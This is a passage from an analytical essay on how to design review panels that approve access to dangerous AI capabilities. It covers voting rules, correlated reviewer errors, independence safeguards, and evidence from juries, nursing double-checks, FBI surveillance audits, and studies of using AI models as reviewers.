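*The Calculus of Committee Composition* (Libby and Glass, 2010) picks the number of judges that minimizes the cost of the judges plus the expected cost of their errors. The same method works here if the developer counts each wrongful refusal as one unit of harm and each wrongful grant as 5,000. The errors of a 3-of-3 panel then cause 183 units of harm a year, and those of a 4-of-5 panel cause 63. The two extra reviewers work 2,000 hours to prevent 120 units of harm, or about 17 hours per unit.

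With seven reviewers, the best rule is 5-of-7. (Sah and Stiglitz find that when reviewers are equally likely to make either error, the best threshold rises by about one for every two reviewers added.) Losses from errors fall to 21 units, but each unit avoided now takes 48 hours. A developer might well be willing to spend 17 hours to avoid one wrongful refusal, but not 48.

Libby and Glass also found that when judges are better than chance but not perfect, a modest improvement in each judge's accuracy can make it worthwhile to hire more of them. If judges are no better than chance, hiring more is a waste of money, and if they are perfect, one is enough.

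Adding weaker judges may make a panel less accurate. Libby and Glass consider a panel of three judges who decide by majority. Each judge is right 80% of the time, and the panel is right 89.6% of the time. Adding judges who are right only 60% of the time lowers the panel's accuracy at first, and it takes 22 of them to raise it above 89.6%.

Adding weak reviewers can do more harm when the approval rule is strict. Suppose the developer has three good reviewers and adds two who each approve 60% of legitimate requests and 40% of malicious ones. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the new panel grants 70% of legitimate requests and 0.5% of malicious ones. The three good reviewers alone, under a 3-of-3 rule, would grant 73% and 0.1%. The larger panel grants more malicious requests because a request can now pass even if one of the good reviewers refuses it. It also grants fewer legitimate requests, so a developer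 with only three good reviewers should use only those three.

### Reviewing all at once or one after another

A panel that requires unanimous approval can save some work by reviewing each request in sequence and stopping at the first refusal. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy. It grants the same requests as a panel whose members all review at once, provided that each reviewer judges the same way in both arrangements.

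When reviewers work in sequence under a 3-of-3 rule, the second sees only the requests the first approved, and the third sees only those both approved. If each reviewer approves a request with probability p, the average number of reviews per request is 1 + p + p², which is 2.71 for a legitimate request (p = 0.9) and 1.11 for a malicious one (p = 0.1). The 500 requests would take about 1,339 reviews in sequence, compared with 1,500 if all three reviewers saw every request.

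This saves only 11%, because 98% of the requests are legitimate and most of those go to the third reviewer. If half the requests were malicious, it would save 36%. Sequential review is therefore more useful early on, when reviewers have many poor applications to weed out, than for a panel that sees mainly good ones.

Having reviewers take turns can also save work under a 4-of-5 rule, because a case is settled as soon as four have approved or two have refused. This would take about 2,107 reviews a year, compared with 2,500 if all five always took part. But an honest requester would usually have to wait for at least four reviews in a row.

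The developer can avoid nearly as many reviews by using two rounds. Four reviewers judge the request at once, and the fifth sees it only if they split three to one in favour. This takes about 2,143 reviews and grants the same requests. Clinical trials use a similar method for reading medical scans, which *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)* calls a "2 + 1" algorithm. In both cases the extra reviewer should not learn how the others voted. Since the fifth reviewer can work out the split from being asked, the developer could also send her some cases that the first four have already settled.

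### When any one person can say yes

When five developers offer the same dangerous capability, an impostor can apply to all of them and needs only one approval. The effect is the same as if one developer let any one of five reviewers approve a request, which no sensible developer would do. If each developer independently approves 10% of malicious requests, the impostor's chance of getting at least one approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

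*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compared two companies that screen projects separately with two offices that must both approve a project. A project that one company rejects can still go to the other, so the companies accept more good projects and more bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz thought that separate companies would probably be more profitable under plausible conditions. Separate screening makes sense for investments, where a bad project loses a limited amount of money, but it makes much less sense for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

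*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines the more general problem of several people who can each release something that affects everyone. In its model, each person estimates the value of the release and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent random error. If the release would do harm and each person has a probability p of judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

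When the true value of a release is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it to be positive. If any one of five people can release alone, the chance of a release is 58%. The most optimistic person decides, even if all five want what is best for everyone and are cautious on average. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

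Bostrom and colleagues give the design of the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public from scrutinising policy. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether publication did more harm than good, but the governments' agreement on secrecy didn't prevent it once one other group was able to publish and disagreed with them.

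If people in this position can't consult one another, each can compensate by being more cautious than they would be alone. Each should consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In one version of the model, two people do best if they act only when the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and for four people the threshold rises to 1. When people can communicate, Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among those able to act. If the five developers voted on every applicant, the impostor would need three approvals instead of one, and her chance of success would fall from 41% to 0.9%.

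Such a vote would be hard to arrange among competitors, who may fear losing customers to less careful rivals, as several DNA companies did. Restricting the vote to those able to act may also skew it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people may lack a capability because they thought it too dangerous to develop, so a vote among those who have it would leave out some of the strongest objectors.

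Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the war in Vietnam was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral acts that turned out well more easily than those that turned out badly. They concede that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in periods when people deferred too much to authority. For dangerous capabilities the objection seems weak, because one bad release can do far more harm than delaying a good one.

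The reverse problem arises when any one person can block something. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the member most opposed to it decides the outcome. A 5-of-5 panel, which needs every reviewer's approval, has the same problem. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request, the panel refuses 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of legitimate requests.

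### Why unanimity may not be as strict as it looks

Requiring unanimous approval may be a less safe way to stop malicious requests than it seems. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that when juries must be unanimous to convict, they can have a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that larger juries can be more likely to convict the innocent. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so she should vote as if they had. That many votes for guilt may outweigh her own doubts. If all the jurors reason this way, they may convict a defendant whom several of them privately think innocent.

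A reviewer on a 5-of-5 panel is in the same position. Suppose she finds a request suspicious. Her refusal matters only if the other four approve. If they voted honestly, the odds that the request is legitimate are 35,721 to 1, even after allowing for her suspicion. Those odds are better than 5,000 to 1, so she should approve. But if her colleagues reason the same way, their approvals are weaker evidence than she assumed.

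In a stable outcome, each reviewer approves about 7% of the requests she finds suspicious. The panel's chance of granting a malicious request then rises from 0.001% to 0.012%, which is still lower than under the 4-of-5 rule. For a panel like this one, the number of honest people unanimity turns away is a stronger argument against it than strategic voting.

By the same reasoning, reviewers have no reason to vote dishonestly under the 3-of-3 rule. If two colleagues approve a request that the third reviewer finds suspicious, the odds in the request's favour are only 441 to 1, so she should refuse. Under 4-of-5, her vote decides the outcome when three colleagues approve and one refuses, and she should again follow her own judgement. Reviewers are tempted to vote dishonestly only when a rule demands more approvals than are needed to justify granting the request.

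Sah and Stiglitz concluded that honest voting would be each member's best choice under plausible conditions. But they compared it only with voting against one's own evidence, and didn't consider a member who approves regardless of the evidence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors sometimes do.

Some evidence suggests that people do vote like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people played a game similar to a jury's decision. When conviction required a unanimous vote, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The individual votes matched Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions better than the groups' decisions did.

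*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) argues that the problem largely disappears in a more realistic model. If jurors can communicate before they vote, or if a split jury leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal, honest voting can again be a stable choice, and unanimity then does better than any other rule. A review panel could imitate a mistrial by sending split cases back for more evidence instead of refusing them. A reviewer with doubts could then say so without having to decide the case alone, and many of the honest requesters whom a strict 5-of-5 rule turns away would get a second chance. However, the extra round of review would mean more work and a longer wait.

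### Why more reviewers may see less

The formula treats p1 and p2 as fixed, however many reviewers there are. In practice, a reviewer who knows that four colleagues will read the same file may read it less carefully. Checking a reference takes her an hour, and the larger the panel, the less likely her vote is to decide the case.

Economists have studied this form of free-riding in committees whose members must make an effort to become informed. According to *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025), Persico found in 2004 that rules requiring large majorities often do badly because they discourage members from gathering information. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, conclude that a committee must be small to have the best chance of choosing correctly. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* argues for letting one member decide when an interested outsider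 supplies some of the information, as a requester does. But a single decision-maker would leave the developer with no protection if that reviewer were corrupt or coerced, so the argument is a better reason to keep the panel small than to abolish it.

Psychologists have looked for the same effect in people who monitor machines. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people tasks like those in a chemical plant's control room. One task was to check a highly reliable automated process, either alone or with a partner. Reviewers face something similar when 98% of requests are legitimate, since nearly every check confirms that nothing is wrong. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two later experiments, which also tested whether feedback on individual performance would help.

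A modest loss of care would cancel the benefit of a larger panel. Suppose five reviewers are less careful because they rely on one another, and each approves 80% of legitimate requests and 20% of malicious ones. Under a 4-of-5 rule, they would grant 74% of legitimate requests and 0.67% of malicious ones. Three careful reviewers under a 3-of-3 rule would grant almost as many legitimate requests and about a seventh as many malicious ones, with 2,000 fewer hours of work.

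Larger panels can also do worse when cases vary in difficulty. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* reproduces the abstract of a 2018 paper by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos on groups that decide by majority. Most of the tasks such groups face are easy, but on a few surprisingly hard ones most members are wrong. Adding members makes the group more accurate on the easy tasks but less accurate on the hard ones. If the loss on the hard tasks outweighs the gain on the easy ones, a moderately sized group does best.

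A hard case for a review panel might be a malicious request forged so convincingly that each reviewer has a 60% chance of approving it. A 3-of-3 panel would grant it 22% of the time, a 4-of-5 panel 34% and a 5-of-7 panel 42%. If one of the 10 malicious requests each year were this good, the 3-of-3 rule would be better than 4-of-5, and refusing everybody would be better than either.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. He worries that guards may free-ride on each other, and that backups can fail together or cause new failures. For instance, each new guard might be the insider the others are meant to stop. He also thinks that organisations that feel safer may take greater risks.

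Each added reviewer is another person who could leak dangerous details from the request files. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three reviewers and 5% with five. Removing details that reviewers don't need would reduce the harm from a leak.

Overconfidence could do more damage. In the example, replacing a 3-of-3 panel with a 4-of-5 panel prevents only 0.0054 wrongful grants a year, or about one every 185 years. If staff trusted the larger panel so much that they sorted requests less carefully, and this let even one malicious request in 185 years be granted without reaching the panel, the whole gain in security would be lost. The larger panel would still make 93 fewer wrongful refusals a year, which is probably the better reason to pay for it.

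### An election lost with one key

A rule that requires everyone to take part also fails if one person cannot. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, had this problem in its 2025 election, which used Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. According to IACR's 2025 election page, members were voting for three directors and four officers, and the first vote ran from 17 October to 16 November.

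In the IACR's 2025 election, three trustees each held a share of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to contribute, so that no two could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes (IACR, 2025). Two did, but the third had irretrievably lost his private key, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could recover the result, so the association declared the election void and began a new one on 21 November. The trustee resigned. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) identifies him as Moti Yung, a well-known cryptographer.

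For the new election, the association adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised the trustees written instructions. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, the chance that lost keys ruin the election falls from about 6% under 3-of-3 to 0.12% under 2-of-3. But two trustees can now collude successfully, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A 3-of-5 rule would have kept that protection and still worked after the loss of two keys, but it would have required two more trustees.

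An absent reviewer is easier to recover from than a lost key, because the panel can bring in a replacement. The panel still needs to decide in advance how to handle absences. If one member of a 4-of-5 panel is ill, requiring all four remaining reviewers to approve would cut the share of legitimate requests granted from 92% to 66%. Accepting three approvals would raise it to 95%, but the panel would grant eight times as many malicious requests as before. A trained substitute avoids both problems because the panel can keep its 4-of-5 rule.

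## Making the reviewers independent

A 4-of-5 panel is as safe as the earlier figures suggest only if its members make unrelated mistakes. The reviewers should therefore have no common interest in the outcome, they should not all rely on the same unchecked information, and each should reach a view before hearing the others.

The review of the virologist's application could fail in any of these ways. Suppose all three reviewers receive a bonus that grows with the number of customers the developer signs up. Even if each reads the file carefully and alone, all of them will lean towards approval. The DNA companies that feared losing customers to less careful competitors had a similar interest.

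Three reviewers who have nothing to gain and have never discussed the case will still make the same mistake if they all believe the impostor's forged letter.

Even if the file is genuine and the reviewers have no stake in the decision, the biologist may open the meeting by saying that the project looks fine, and the lawyer and the security specialist, who know less biology, may keep their doubts to themselves. Private votes before the discussion would mostly prevent this, but they wouldn't reveal a forged letter or stop a bonus from influencing a reviewer.

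### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that supports the belief that several judges are better than one. As *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) summarises it, if each voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

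The theorem works because separate mistakes tend to cancel out. In a large group of independent voters, the share who are right will almost certainly be close to 60%, so the majority will be right. If all 101 voters took their opinion from one newspaper that was right 60% of the time, the majority would also be right only 60% of the time.

Whether two reviewers are independent depends on whether the malicious requests that deceive one are also more likely to deceive the other. A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether they are, because it may come from shared competence or from shared mistakes. In the running example, each reviewer is right about 90% of requests, so two whose errors were unrelated would still agree on 82% of them.

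### What correlation and shared error do

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two judges both accept the same false claim. They apply it to AI models, but it holds for people too:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two judges' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and, for judges with equal error rates, 1 if they always err together. If two reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of malicious requests, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so both approve 1% of malicious requests when ρ is 0 and 3.7% when ρ is 0.3. With 10 malicious requests a year, a 2-of-2 panel makes a wrongful grant about every ten years when ρ is 0 and about every three years when ρ is 0.3. The second reviewer catches 90% of the first one's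 wrongful approvals when ρ is 0, but only 63% when ρ is 0.3.

A second reviewer is still worth having when errors are correlated in this way, but an error that all the reviewers share does far more damage to a strict panel. Suppose that in 2% of malicious cases the requester has a forgery so good that every reviewer believes it, and that in the other 98% the reviewers err independently as before. The 4-of-5 panel's chance of granting a malicious request rises from 0.046% to 2.05% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00046). It now makes a wrongful grant about once every five years instead of once in more than two centuries.

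The developer could easily overlook this problem. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors on malicious requests would be only about 0.15, even though the panel would wrongly grant 44 times as many requests as it would if their errors were independent. The voting records wouldn't reveal the problem either, because no reviewer dissents when a forgery deceives them all.

The panel now scores −1.17 on the β measure, which weighs the benefit of legitimate grants against the harm of malicious ones. Refusing every request scores 0, so the developer would do better to close the programme. The panel does better than refusing everyone only if the shared error rate is below about 0.85%. Adding reviewers can't solve this, because a forgery that deceives everybody also deceives the new members. Even a panel that made no other mistakes would score −1.04.

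This result depends on the assumption that a wrongful grant does 5,000 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. With a 2% shared error, the panel is still worth running if the ratio is below about 2,200. For the most dangerous capabilities, though, the developer would gain more from making forgeries harder than from any change to the voting rule.

### Surveillance files that many officials had approved

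An audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) by the US Justice Department's inspector general showed how a long chain of approvals can rest on a few poor checks. The FBI needs permission from a special court to spy on someone in the United States under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The target doesn't know about the application, so nobody appears in court to dispute it.

Since 2001, the FBI has required the agent requesting the surveillance to keep a "Woods File", with a document to support every factual statement in the application. The agent signs a form to confirm that the file is complete, and a supervisor signs to confirm having checked it. The Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the other approvals. The request needs approval from supervisors and lawyers in the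 field office, unit and section chiefs at headquarters, and lawyers in the general counsel's office. A Justice Department lawyer then drafts the application, and another usually reviews it. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies its purpose, and the attorney general or a senior deputy approves it before it goes to a judge.

*Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) describes an audit that compared 29 applications from eight field offices with their Woods Files. The FBI couldn't find four of the files. In each of the other 25 applications, the auditors found statements that the file didn't support or that it contradicted. The applications averaged about 20 such problems each, and the worst had about 65.

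The court had approved all 29. Most of the officials in the chain judged whether the facts, as stated, justified surveillance. They relied on the agent and the supervisor for those facts, and were not supposed to compare the statements with the documents. Another senior official would have read the same unsupported statements. The supervisor's check mattered most, and DOJ OIG found that the files generally contained no evidence of how thorough it had been.

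The audit doesn't show that the court approved surveillance it should have refused. After checking its own records, the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications. The department considered four material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision, and maintained that none had undermined the grounds for surveillance. Officials later found support outside the Woods File for another 209 statements. The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgement rather than at random, so the figures aren't an estimate for all applications.

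Still, one of the material errors shows how a statement can mislead every later reader. An application reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target had done so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement. A reviewer who saw only the application could hardly have guessed the motive.

Errors can also carry over from one approval to the next. Surveillance orders of this kind last up to 90 days, and the FBI requires agents to reverify old statements before each renewal. Some agents told Horowitz's auditors that they had verified only the new statements, and in one case the errors in the first application reappeared in every renewal. The virologist's six-month limit protects the developer only if someone reverifies her job and project when the six months end.

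### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide evidence on the simpler question of whether a second person catches more errors when the first doesn't tell her what to expect. Many require two nurses to check a dose before giving it. In an independent check, each nurse goes back to the original order and works out the dose alone. In what researchers call a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second what she should find. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and asks, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

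In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of them and explained step by step how to do one. The nurses independently checked only 36, or 1%. For 92.5% they did a prompted check, and for the rest an incomplete check or none. The error rate was about the same whether or not a second nurse had checked, at 72 and 71 errors per 100 doses. A check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

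Independent checks were too rare in Sydney to measure their effect. A later experiment measured it by planting errors in simulated doses checked by 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Nurses who checked alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently caught 78%. If each nurse in a pair had checked as well as nurses did alone, and their misses had been unrelated, pairs would have caught about 89%. They probably fell short because some errors are hard for anyone to see and because nurses with less than five years' experience checked less carefully when they knew a colleague would check too. Pairs of these less experienced nurses did no better than one nurse alone, whereas among experienced nurses detection rose from 63% to 83%.

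These results support independent checking by competent people, but the experiment did not compare it with prompted checking. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, cites an earlier review as evidence that independent checks catch more dosing errors, but also reports that none of the studies in that earlier review analysed error rates separately for the two kinds of check. The case for independence therefore still rests partly on the reasoning behind it.

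Even an independent check can fail when a mistake has an outside cause. ISMP distinguishes these mistakes, such as misreading a confusing label, from those that arise within one person, such as a slip in arithmetic. A second person will rarely make the same slip but may well misread the same label. Similarly, a forged letter that deceives one reviewer may well deceive the others on the panel.

Rules alone won't make reviewers independent if the work makes independent checking difficult. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skip or shorten checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that prompted checks had become a way to get the two signatures that hospital policy required. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for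 a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts.

### Checking the facts separately

The most useful remedy for shared error is to have someone verify the important facts at their source before the reviewers vote. In the example, verification would have to expose nearly three in five of the forgeries that would otherwise deceive everyone for the 4-of-5 panel to do better than refusing every request. If it exposed nine in ten, the shared error rate would fall to 0.2%, the panel's score would rise to 0.67, and the panel would wrongly grant a request about once every 41 years.

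Spending an extra hour verifying each of the 500 cases would take 500 hours a year, while adding a sixth reviewer would take 1,000 hours and would not help with the forgeries. But verification makes honest requesters wait for other people to answer the developer's questions, and some of those people will never reply.

The person who verifies the facts can become a new source of shared error, as the FBI's agents did. A second person should therefore repeat the check on the few facts that would change the decision, without seeing the first person's result. She should start from the public register or the university's switchboard, as a nurse doing an independent check starts from the original order. Specific instructions also help. In one simulation that ISMP cites, nurses with a checklist caught 15% of errors in which the medicine was meant for another patient, and 80% when the checklist specifically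 prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

### Outsiders and people with different expertise

US federal rules for research ethics boards are meant to build independence into the membership. Each board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science and at least one with nonscientific areas. At least one must have no other connection with the institution and no immediate relative who has one. When the board meets to review a study, a majority of members must be present, including at least one who isn't a scientist.

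An outside member has less reason to protect the institution's income or a colleague's project. But one outsider among five can't block a request alone under a majority rule, or even under a 4-of-5 rule, where blocking takes two refusals. The developer could require her approval as well as that of three of the other four reviewers. In the running example, this would raise wrongful refusals from 40 to 72 a year and hardly reduce wrongful grants, so it would be worth doing only if the developer suspected that its own staff shared a bias towards approval. Outsiders also need payment, security checks and time to learn the work. A fixed fee for each case, whatever the decision, would avoid giving them a financial stake in the outcome.

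Members with different expertise may be less likely to make the same mistakes, because they notice different things. A biologist may overlook a shared account that a security specialist would spot. But a reviewer with different expertise helps only if she is accurate enough. Suppose a panel has two biologists who each wrongly approve 10% of malicious requests, with a correlation of 0.3, so that both approve 3.7%. Replacing one of them with an outsider whose errors are unrelated to the other biologist's would reduce wrongful grants only if the outsider wrongly approved fewer than 37% of malicious requests. Someone who understood little of the file might well approve more than that.

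Membership rules also don't give a board any new information. The ethics board that voted 7–0 for a made-up device had more members than the rules require.

### Recusal and random assignment

A reviewer with a personal interest in a case should step aside. The US ethics rules bar board members from reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest, except to give information the board asks for. The exception is sensible because, in a small field, the people who best understand a project are often the applicant's collaborators or rivals. If the panel's biologist once wrote a paper with the virologist, he could explain the method and leave before the others judged the request. A rival should also step aside, since he might gain from a refusal.

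Recusal depends on reviewers declaring their interests and, like any absence, requires trained substitutes. It works badly for an interest that all the reviewers have, such as shares in the developer, because nobody is left to take over.

Assigning reviewers at random helps guard against undeclared conflicts of interest. Suppose the developer has 15 trained reviewers and randomly draws five for each case. A requester can't choose a sympathetic reviewer or easily predict who will be worth bribing. Two friends in the pool would sit together on only about 10% of cases, so they would have fewer chances to get into the habit of deferring to each other. The developer should draw separately from each speciality, or some panels will have no biologist.

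With the larger pool, each reviewer would see about 167 cases a year instead of 500 and get less practice, and the developer would have to train and vet three times as many people. Random assignment also doesn't protect against mistakes that the whole pool would make.

### Institutions that review their own researchers

Research institutions know their scientists well but also benefit from their work, and people have long disagreed about how far to trust the institutions as reviewers. *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), advice from the think tank Institute for Progress to the White House science office, criticised a system that left the oversight of risky pathogen research to the discretion of academic institutions. It said the resulting patchwork of policies was confusing and had many gaps.

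Even so, the institute wanted to leave the task with institutions. They, rather than the scientist leading a project, would identify which research was risky, and outsiders would check how well they did so. The National Institutes of Health would regularly review the local biosafety committees, examine a sample of their decisions for completeness and carry out spot audits, with anonymised findings made public.

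Feldman and colleagues propose that institutions vouch for their researchers. They think an institution is better placed than an AI developer to judge a researcher's qualifications and intentions. But they acknowledge that an institution can't see how the researcher uses a model, so they don't regard its vetting as a complete safeguard.

The main objection is that a university gains money and prestige from its researchers' projects, and its committee members may be the applicant's friends or need her goodwill later. Spot audits only partly address this, because they usually come after the decision. A developer should treat the university's support for the virologist as evidence in the request file, not as one of the panel's approvals. That way, it can use what the university knows without relying on its judgement.

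The developer has a similar conflict of interest, because it earns money from the access its own panel grants. It could at least keep the reviewers out of the sales department and avoid tying their pay to how many requests they approve.

### Can an AI system be one of the reviewers?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that filling several reviewer seats with AI models from different companies would add much less protection than the same number of independent reviewers. A developer may still want to use models because they can read a request file in seconds.

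Kohli gave nine models from seven developers a set of language problems, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an answer as right if it was the one most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 problems, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

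Kohli expressed this as a number of independent votes using a formula from survey statistics, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could never raise the total above about 2.6. Groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 votes by the same measure, though the comparison favours people because their majority defined the right answers.

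Other researchers found the same pattern with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

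Choosing models from different families, such as those of rival companies, helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, using the models' internal activity to judge which claims they accepted. By one method, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and by another method it was slightly higher. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

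More capable models may not solve the problem of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors. But they also make fewer errors, which can matter more. If two models each wrongly approve 2% of malicious requests and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will approve 1.2% of those requests, compared with 3.7% for two reviewers who each approve 10% with a correlation of 0.3. Some of the models in these studies are well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

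All these studies compare models with one another. A developer considering putting one AI reviewer on a human panel needs to know whether the same requests deceive the model and the people. Kohli leaves mixed panels as an open question. The developer could test this by giving both the same fabricated requests. A model might detect a contradiction between two pages of a long project plan when tired people miss it. But if it reads only the request file, a good forgery will probably deceive it too. Letting it search public registers would give it information that the requester doesn't control.

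Until there is better evidence, an AI system's objection should lead to another check, and its approval shouldn't count as one of the four approvals a request needs. If the system were as accurate as the human reviewers, it would object to about 58 of the 500 requests a year, so spending an extra hour on each would take only about 58 hours. Giving the system a veto would raise the number of wrongful refusals from 40 to 85 a year if its errors were unrelated to the panel's.

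Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to find some errors without knowing the right answers, which is to ask a model about a claim and its opposite in separate questions. A developer could ask whether the virologist's plan requires unrestricted assistance, and then whether it could go ahead without it. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. This test wouldn't expose a model that is consistently wrong, which is more dangerous to trust than an inconsistent one.

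A model can also make the human reviewers less independent. If it summarizes each file and all five people read the summary instead of the documents, they all miss whatever it leaves out. The developer should either withhold the summary until the reviewers have voted or have at least two of them work only from the original documents.

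## How reviewers should judge a case and how much time it needs

Reviewers who start out independent can lose their independence as soon as they talk to one another. If they never talk, though, nobody benefits from what a colleague has noticed. The following procedure keeps their judgements separate at first and lets them pool what they know afterwards:

1. Each reviewer reads the request file alone.
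2. Each records a private vote, with the reasons for it and the facts behind them.
3. The reviewers exchange their reasons and facts but keep their votes to themselves.
4. They discuss anything they disagree about or had not all noticed.
5. They vote again, still in private.
6. The panel records both sets of votes and the reasons of anyone who dissents.

### Why reviewers should vote before they talk

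The private vote guards against conformity. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked 123 people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each answered after hearing several others, all secretly working for Asch, give the same wrong answer. The subjects gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

Later experiments confirmed the effect, though it was often smaller. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an average of 25% across 44 close replications. In their own version, with 210 people in Bern, subjects were wrong 33% of the time, or 25% if they earned money for correct answers. Reviewers also have a reason to be accurate, but their cases are much harder than comparing lines. Franzen and Mader describe a 90-person experiment in which a reward for accuracy reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. Other studies of rewards have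 had conflicting results, so a panel shouldn't count on high stakes to keep its members independent.

Reviewers may also follow whoever speaks first. Suppose the panel skips the private vote and the biologist, who approves 10% of malicious requests, opens the meeting. If each of the other four adopts his view instead of her own a quarter of the time, a panel that requires four of five votes grants about 1% of malicious requests, more than 20 times as many as when all five judge separately.

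The evidence that people follow the first speaker is weaker than it once seemed. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that the first proposal strongly influenced a group's decision. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, tested this on 1,544 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The reviewers had already written separate reviews and disagreed about the papers. For about half the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion, and for the rest they asked the least favourable. The conference accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second. Chance could explain the difference, and it was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

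In two of the older studies, people chose whether to speak first, so the first speakers may simply have been the most assertive. The conference result is encouraging for a panel that votes before it talks, but the trial didn't include reviewers who had written nothing beforehand, so it can't show that writing a review first protected those who did. The reviewers also didn't know one another's names, and a senior biologist may be harder to contradict on a panel that meets in person.

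### Why they should exchange facts before votes

Discussion is most valuable when each reviewer knows something the others don't. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example with three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two facts that point to guilt, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Without discussion, all three would vote to convict, but if they shared what they knew, they would have three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

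Something similar could happen with an impostor's application. The biologist might notice an odd choice of virus, the lawyer an odd job title, and the security specialist an odd email address. Each might dismiss the one oddity they saw as a slip, even though all three together would be alarming.

Groups decide badly when the relevant facts are split among their members, a situation psychologists call a *hidden profile*. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that such groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact. Members tend to discuss what they all already know and to bring up facts that support the option they prefer.

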